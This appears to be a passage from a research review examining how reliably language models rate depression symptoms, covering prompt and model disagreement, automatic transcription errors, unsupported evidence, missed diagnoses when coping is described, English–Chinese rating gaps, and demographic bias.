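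Two-stage methods usually have more inputs than this. Lee and colleagues used 23 separate ratings in their regression, and a regression that gives low mood more weight than appetite can change how people rank as well as the level of their scores. That may improve the ranking, but it can't add information that the ratings lack. If two language models rate the same person's mood differently, regressions fitted separately to each model's ratings will often still make different predictions.

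This explains how Lin's results can be consistent with the stable accuracy that Lee and colleagues reported when they reworded their prompt. Lee and colleagues fitted the regression to data, which removed any fixed offset in the ratings before they measured the error. They also compared versions of one 70-billion-parameter model, while Lin's largest disagreements came from changing the model. Rewording mattered much less, and the psychiatrist wording changed only 7% of decisions.

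Two versions of a method can have the same average error but make their larger errors on different people. Suppose both have a mean absolute error of 3 points, and their errors are roughly normal. If the errors are independent, the two predictions for the same person differ by 4.2 points on average. If the errors have a correlation of 0.8, the predictions still differ by 1.9 points on average. A difference of that size is often enough to move someone with a predicted total between 8 and 12 across the threshold of 10. Lee and colleagues could check this by counting how many of their 132 test participants crossed the threshold after the rewording.

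The regressions in HiMA-MDD, which removed false alarms but found no additional cases, probably also mainly corrected ratings that were too high. Kaliosis and colleagues found a similar effect for PTSD when they rescaled models' estimates to match the spread of the questionnaire scores. The average error of Llama 3.1 70B fell from 10.95 to 8.25 points, but its correlation with the questionnaire hardly changed (0.426 and 0.434). GPT-5 had little to gain from rescaling, and its error rose from 7.89 to 8.49.

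*Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act* (2026) proposes that developers measure how often models with similar overall accuracy disagree about individual cases. Lin recommends the same for depression ratings, and also recommends fixing a default version, using local questionnaires to set the cut-off, and checking again after any change to the model, the software or the prompt.

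### Larger models and human raters

Lin ran every model on a local workstation, so the largest had 21 billion parameters. The models answered without writing out any reasoning first. Larger models that reason before answering may disagree less. Lin found that bigger models ranked people better, which suggests this could be true for rankings, but the share of people the largest models flagged still varied by tens of percentage points.

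Vail and colleagues tested five larger models, including Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Pro, and had them justify each score in writing. On the Hamilton depression scale, Llama 4 Scout ranked the patients slightly better than OpenAI's open model GPT OSS (rank correlations of 0.85 and 0.80 with the clinicians' totals), but its average error was larger, at 4.4 points against 3.2. On the Hamilton anxiety scale, Llama 4 Scout's average error was 16.6 points, while the other four models' were between 2.2 and 3.9. Larger models that justify their scores can therefore still have offsets, though most of these models were much closer to one another than Lin's were.

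Another limit is that both sets of interviews came from one laboratory. After seeing the results for the newer interviews, Lin added the analyses of who gets flagged and of recalibration, so those analyses are exploratory. The 880 combinations include some that few clinics would choose, such as reversed letters, and the size of the disagreement depends on which combinations are included.

No clinicians rated these transcripts, so Lin can't say whether people would have agreed more. Lin cites a 1971 study in which American and British psychiatrists disagreed after watching the same videotaped interviews, and the profession later introduced explicit diagnostic criteria to reduce such differences. In the PTSD study, two expert raters who read 187 of the transcripts agreed almost perfectly (intraclass correlation 0.96), but their estimates had a correlation of only 0.44 with the participants'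 own scores, compared with 0.59 for GPT-5. Having a panel of clinicians rate the DAIC-WOZ transcripts on the PHQ-8 would show how much of the 40% disagreement comes from the models and how much from interviews that leave most symptoms unmentioned.

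## Evidence use, transcription errors and prompt language

Lin changed the model, the wording and the answer format, but gave every rater English transcripts and collected only scores. Three other studies from 2026 examined errors in automatic transcription, the evidence models cite for a rating, and the language of the text and prompt. All three collected an overall score or verdict instead of a rating for each symptom, so their implications for a downstream model are partly inferred.

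### Repeated runs and automatic transcripts

A service that rates spoken interviews would normally use software to transcribe them. Loweimi, de la Fuente Garcia and colleagues (2026), in *Can We Trust LLMs for Mental Health Screening?*, measured how automatic transcription affects the scores. They used recordings of 111 people in Scotland, who each talked for one or two minutes (152 words on average) about their daily lives during the COVID-19 lockdown. On the same day, the speakers filled in the Hospital Anxiety and Depression Scale (HADS), whose depression part runs from 0 to 21.

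Three open models estimated the HADS scores from four transcripts of each recording, one made by people and three by versions of the speech recogniser Whisper. The word error rate is the number of words the software replaces, drops or adds, divided by the number of words spoken. It ranged from 8.6% to 10.1% across the three versions, so the least accurate version made about 15 errors in an average recording. Each model rated each transcript three times with random sampling. The table gives the depression results for the human transcripts and the least accurate automatic ones.

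| Model | Agreement between runs: human | Agreement between runs: automatic | Correlation with HADS: human | Correlation with HADS: automatic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4 (14.7 billion parameters) | about 0.9 | about 0.9 | 0.56 | 0.51 |
| Gemma 2 9B | about 0.95 | about 0.95 | 0.48 | 0.38 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.82 | 0.38 | 0.48 | 0.42 |

Agreement here means the intraclass correlation. Llama's sharp drop in agreement is the clearest result, because its three runs on the automatic transcripts often gave the same person quite different scores. For Phi-4 and Gemma, switching to an automatic transcript changed the depression score by only 0.5 to 0.9 points on average.

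All three models' depression scores agreed slightly less with the questionnaire after automatic transcription. With 111 people, the standard error of such a change in correlation is roughly 0.045, so Phi-4's drop of 0.05 could easily be chance, but Gemma's drop of 0.10 probably isn't. Phi-4's anxiety scores agreed slightly better with the questionnaire after automatic transcription (0.50 against 0.47). Loweimi and colleagues suggest this is because Whisper removed sounds such as "erm", which Phi-4 had treated as signs of anxiety. "Erm" was the keyword Phi-4 cited most often for anxiety, but a gain of 0.03 is too small to confirm the explanation.

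The correlations in the table overstate how well Llama would do in use, because Loweimi and colleagues averaged the three runs before calculating them. If the runs' errors are independent, the average of three runs with an agreement of 0.38 has a reliability of 3 × 0.38 / (1 + 2 × 0.38), or 0.65. A single run would then correlate with the questionnaire at about 0.42 × √(0.38 / 0.65), or 0.32. The same calculation for human transcripts gives 0.45.

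A downstream model fitted to ratings from human transcripts would give too much weight to Llama's noisier ratings, and its prediction for a person could change each time the rater ran. Refitting it to ratings from automatic transcripts would reduce that weight, but the model would miss more cases. Averaging three runs, as Loweimi and colleagues recommend, helps whether or not the model is refitted.

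These results cover a narrow range of error rates and short recordings by people with mostly mild symptoms. Word error rate also counts a dropped "erm" the same as a dropped "not", although "I'm sleeping" and "I'm not sleeping" should get opposite labels. *Predicting Psychological Well-Being from Spontaneous Speech using LLMs* (2026), which uses the same recordings, warns that speech recognisers can also add phrases that nobody spoke, and relies on human transcripts for that reason. Lin's 86 newer interviews had automatic transcripts, and raters disagreed on them about as often as on the manual DAIC-WOZ transcripts. But the participants differed too, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of transcription.

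### Keywords in the transcript and evidence for the score

Loweimi and colleagues also asked the models for keywords from the transcript that influenced each score. For depression, about 94% of Phi-4's keywords and 95% of Gemma's were in the transcript, allowing for small differences in spelling. Llama's figure was 81%, because it often gave clinical labels such as "social withdrawal" instead of the speaker's own words.

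A keyword can appear in the transcript without supporting the score, as "sleep" does in "I sleep fine", and the study did not check for this. It measured the overlap between two keyword lists as the number of keywords they share divided by the number that appear in either, so two lists of five with one in common would score 1/9, or 0.11. Different models' depression keywords overlapped by only 0.07 to 0.17, although Phi-4's and Gemma's depression scores had a rank correlation of 0.84. Even the same model's keywords changed between runs, with an overlap of 0.62 for Gemma, 0.38 for Phi-4 and 0.21 for Llama.

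Loweimi and colleagues conclude that presenting one model's keywords as the reason for a score overstates how certain the reasoning is. Low keyword overlap is weaker evidence that the keywords are irrelevant, because two careful readers could pick different phrases from a long list of complaints. Deleting the cited words and rerunning the model would test directly whether they affect the score, as it would for DORIS's explanations.

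Xu and colleagues, who built EviDial, tested more directly whether the transcripts supported the models' answers. Three models (Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, GPT-5 mini and Qwen-plus) judged whether a symptom was present in 87 participant-symptom pairs, and each got 52 right. All three were right on the same 42 pairs, but the transcript contained sufficient evidence for the answer in only eight of these. The evidence was partial or absent in 28 and contradicted the answer in six.

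Requiring a decisive quotation did not help. The share of all predictions that were correct but lacked sufficient support was 48% to 49% with the plain prompt and 47% to 54% with the quotation rule. This share fell to 21% to 40% when the models could abstain for lack of evidence, but they then answered only 35% to 68% of the questions.

Xu and colleagues' definition of support makes these figures look worse. Their reference labels came from a panel of language models that never found sufficient evidence that a symptom was absent, so every correct "no" counted as unsupported. This explains only part of the problem, because 76% of the pairs with a positive questionnaire or clinician score also lacked sufficient evidence. Two people labelled 120 pairs without seeing the panel's answers, and a third settled disagreements. Their labels matched the panel's on 76.5% of the pairs. By the human labels,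 79% of the models' correct answers were unsupported, compared with 82% by the panel's labels.

As with LMIQ's answers, unsupported labels can still help a downstream model predict a total. But if "she said she eats well" and "nobody mentioned food" are both scored zero, a regression can't distinguish them unless they are recorded separately. *EDA* (2026) uses a prompt that tells the model to list explicit denials separately, leave unsupported items empty and take each quotation from a numbered segment. A short program can check whether a quotation is in its segment, but a person or another model still has to judge whether it supports the symptom.

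### Missed depression in interviews about stress

*When Symptoms Are Not Enough* (Zhu, Korhummel and colleagues, 2026) studies cases where a model's written rationale mentions symptoms but its verdict is "no". It uses 555 interviews in which adults described stressful experiences, their ways of coping and the support they had. The interviewers did not ask about symptoms. The models' verdicts were compared with diagnoses from a separate interview, the Structured Clinical Interview for DSM, which found major depression in 81 people, PTSD in 125 and an anxiety disorder in 150.

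Five models read each transcript and, for one disorder at a time, wrote a two- or three-sentence rationale followed by "yes" or "no". The last row of the table gives the accuracy of answering "no" for everyone.

| Model | Depression | Anxiety | PTSD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 | 0.80 | 0.65 | 0.65 |
| DeepSeek | 0.78 | 0.62 | 0.73 |
| GPT-4o Mini | 0.77 | 0.49 | 0.78 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 0.86 | 0.72 | 0.81 |
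| GPT-5 Mini | 0.85 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| Always "no" | 0.85 | 0.73 | 0.77 |

The best accuracy, 0.86 for depression, is less than one percentage point higher than the accuracy of never diagnosing anyone. The averages that Zhu and colleagues report for found and missed cases imply that GPT-4.1 Mini found 23 of the 81 people with depression and missed 58. Its accuracy of 0.86 means it also wrongly flagged about 20 people without depression.

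Zhu and colleagues then counted keywords for symptoms, impaired functioning and protective context (coping, support and preserved functioning) in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationales. The table shows the average counts for people whose disorder the model found and people whose disorder it missed, with asterisks marking significant differences.

| Keywords per rationale | Depression: found / missed | Anxiety: found / missed | PTSD: found / missed |
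|---|---|---|---|
| Symptoms | 3.35 / 3.69 | 3.52 / 4.20* | 4.67 / 6.34* |
| Impaired functioning | 0.57 / 0.16* | 0.39 / 0.22 | 0.46 / 0.32 |
| Protective context | 0.78 / 1.33 | 0.74 / 1.28* | 1.00 / 1.17 |

For anxiety, the rationales for missed cases mentioned both more symptoms and more protective context than those for found cases, as the study's main claim predicts. For PTSD, they mentioned more symptoms but not significantly more protective context. For depression, the only significant difference was that the rationales for missed cases mentioned impairment less often. The difference in protective context was as large for depression as for anxiety, but it is less certain because there were only 23 found cases of depression.

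The symptom counts may be misleading, because Zhu and colleagues describe no step for handling negation. In their sample rationale, the model writes that there are no clear reports of low mood, anhedonia (loss of pleasure) or hopelessness, and ends with "no". A plain keyword count would treat those terms as symptom evidence, which would explain why more symptom words predicted a "no" for all three disorders. The impairment list also contains "difficulty sleeping" and "difficulty concentrating", which are symptoms of depression. The protective list contains "family" and "therapist", which a keyword count would treat as protective whatever the person said about them. Zhu and colleagues caution that a rationale is output text and may not reflect how the model reached its answer.

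### When discounting symptoms is sound

The DSM-5 requires distress or impairment as well as symptoms, so a clinician may have good reason not to diagnose depression in someone with several symptoms. For each standard deviation more protective context in GPT-4.1 Mini's rationale, the odds that it answered "yes" to depression fell by 54%, and the odds that the person had depression fell by 38%. For the same increase in impairment, the odds of a "yes" roughly doubled, and the odds of a diagnosis rose by 38%. The model may give both kinds of evidence too much weight, although the comparison is uneven because it wrote the rationale and the verdict together.

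Discounting is a mistake when a model treats coping as proof of health. Distress alone can satisfy the DSM-5 rule, so someone who goes to work every day but feels wretched can still have major depression. Coping skills and a supportive partner are not exclusion criteria. When the criterion is a PHQ-8 total, discounting for good functioning is always an error, because the eight items measure only how often each symptom occurs. It is also an error in symptom annotation, because having friends does not change how many nights a week someone sleeps badly.

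If a model lowers each of the eight PHQ-8 ratings by half a point when someone describes a close family, a person whose total should be 12 gets 8 and screens negative. A regression on the eight ratings alone can't correct this, because someone with milder symptoms could also total 8 without the lowered ratings. If the model rates family support separately, the regression can learn to add the four points back. Zhu and colleagues tested only yes-or-no verdicts, so nobody knows how often symptom ratings fall in this way. The prompt in *EDA* includes a rule meant to prevent this, which says that illness, medication and life events may qualify a reported symptom but do not automatically erase it.

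### The same posts in English and Chinese

In *Language Shapes Mental Health Evaluations in Large Language Models*, Xu and Hu (2026) tested whether a model rates the same text equally in two languages. They gave GPT-4o and Alibaba's Qwen3-32B English social media posts and Chinese translations, with instructions in the same language as the post. Each post had a human label of minimal, mild, moderate or severe depression. The published error rates imply about 1,000 posts. Each model rated each version 30 times, and the most frequent answer counted as its rating.

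| Model and language | Correct | Too high | Too low | Average error, in levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, English | 44.6% | 36.9% | 18.5% | +0.29 |
| GPT-4o, Chinese | 43.3% | 35.0% | 21.7% | +0.21 |
| Qwen3, English | 44.7% | 42.9% | 12.4% | +0.49 |
| Qwen3, Chinese | 41.7% | 42.9% | 15.4% | +0.45 |

GPT-4o rated 43 posts too low only in Chinese and 11 only in English. For Qwen3, the numbers were 46 and 17. Both gaps are far larger than expected by chance, but they amount to about three more underestimates per 100 posts in Chinese than in English. Both models still rated severity too high on average in both languages. In English, the two models' average errors differed by 0.19 of a level, more than twice GPT-4o's difference between languages. Although small, the difference between languages matters because it was largest for moderate and severe posts.

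Xu and Hu translated the posts with DeepL, had GPT-4.1 compare the meanings, and inspected a random sample themselves. They also ran two checks with fewer repetitions. In the first, they removed the opening line that tells the model it is a text classifier, and the gap remained (46 against 9 for GPT-4o, 40 against 12 for Qwen3). In the second, they used Google's translations instead of DeepL's. The gap held for Qwen3 (33 against 10) but shrank for GPT-4o to 24 against 15, which could be chance.

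Neither check covered the definitions of the four levels, which differ slightly between the two prompts. The English definition of severe depression includes clear suicidal ideation, whereas the Chinese one lists suicidal intent, plans or recent self-harm. The Chinese definition of mild depression covers people who can only partly keep up their daily lives, while the English one allows only a mild effect on functioning. Both differences would lower the Chinese ratings, particularly for the more serious posts. Running the Chinese posts with the English instructions would show how much of the gap comes from the definitions.

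Xu and Hu suspect that social attitudes in the training data contribute to the lower severity ratings. Both models gave more stigmatising answers in Chinese on most of the questionnaires about mental illness, but the study did not test whether this caused the lower ratings.

A smaller experiment by Jia, Lam and Wang (2026), *Language and cultural prompts influence large language models' responses*, avoids the problem of the definitions. It asked GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 to rate how depressed a friend was, from 0 to 100, after a two-sentence message about poor concentration and lack of energy. GPT-4o's average rating was 68.2 in English and 66.7 in Chinese. DeepSeek's was 62.9 in English, and it answered exactly 40 every time in Chinese. Telling GPT-4o that the people involved lived in China raised its rating from 66.3 to 68.6, whereas prompting it in Chinese lowered the rating, so a prompt's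 language and the culture it describes can have different effects. The experiment used only one message, but the direction of the language effect agrees with Xu and Hu's results.

A downstream model fitted to ratings of English text would flag too few people who write in Chinese. A separate regression or cut-off for each language would correct this, but it would not separate moderate from severe cases if the ratings in one language had merged them. Xu and Hu's posts were all translations, and people who write in Chinese may describe depression differently, for instance with more emphasis on physical complaints.

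### Group differences in symptom labels

No published study appears to have measured whether language models' symptom labels are less accurate for some races, genders or dialects. The closest evidence comes from the Twitter study of ADHD and autism, where the symptom labels had lower precision for autistic users. Other research has examined group differences in overall verdicts.

In Zhu and colleagues' data, all five models were more accurate about depression in men than in women, by 5 to 17 percentage points. GPT-4.1 Mini was right about 91% of the men and 82% of the women. A model that misses most cases will be less accurate in whichever group has the higher rate of depression. If 7% of the men and 21% of the women were depressed, identical error rates for both sexes would produce almost exactly these two figures, and the number of depressed participants would fit the 81 diagnoses. Zhu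 and colleagues don't report diagnoses by sex, so the gap isn't evidence of bias. Accuracy was also 3 to 8 points lower for non-White participants, but they made up less than a quarter of the sample, and these gaps are at most slightly more than two standard errors.

Junias, Kini and Chaspari (2025), in *Assessing Algorithmic Bias in Language-Based Depression Detection*, used measures that don't depend on how common depression is. GPT-4o-mini, with one labelled example in the prompt, found 81% of the depressed women in DAIC-WOZ and 74% of the depressed men. With 23 depressed women and 19 depressed men, this is a difference of one or two people. Their race comparison includes only three depressed Hispanic participants. They count 42 depressed people among 186, but 57 of the full 189 reach the PHQ-8 threshold, so at least 12 depressed participants seem to be among their controls.

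Bias may be greater between age groups than between men and women. In *Exploring biases related to the use of large language models*, Perez-Toro, Dineley and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on short English, Spanish and Dutch speech transcripts to predict whether people scored 10 or more on the PHQ-8. Differences between age groups were consistently larger than differences between men and women, which varied in direction and size with the model.

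The evidence on dialect comes from outside depression research. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that all 19 models it tested rated texts in African American English as less professional in tone than texts in standard American English. All 19 also rated them as angrier, but the difference was smaller and was significant for only nine models. A similar tendency could affect labels for agitation or low mood, but nobody has tested this.

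A downstream regression fitted mainly to one group corrects for that group's rating offset, so it would leave a difference in ratings between groups largely unchanged. Going by Lin's results, a rater that overestimated scores by two points more for speakers of another dialect than for the main group could flag about 26 more of those speakers per 100.

Researchers could start with DAIC-WOZ, which has item scores for 142 participants and records their gender and race. They would compare each rating with the participant's own answer within each group. The smallest groups have too few people to detect anything but large differences, so a convincing test would need new interviews.
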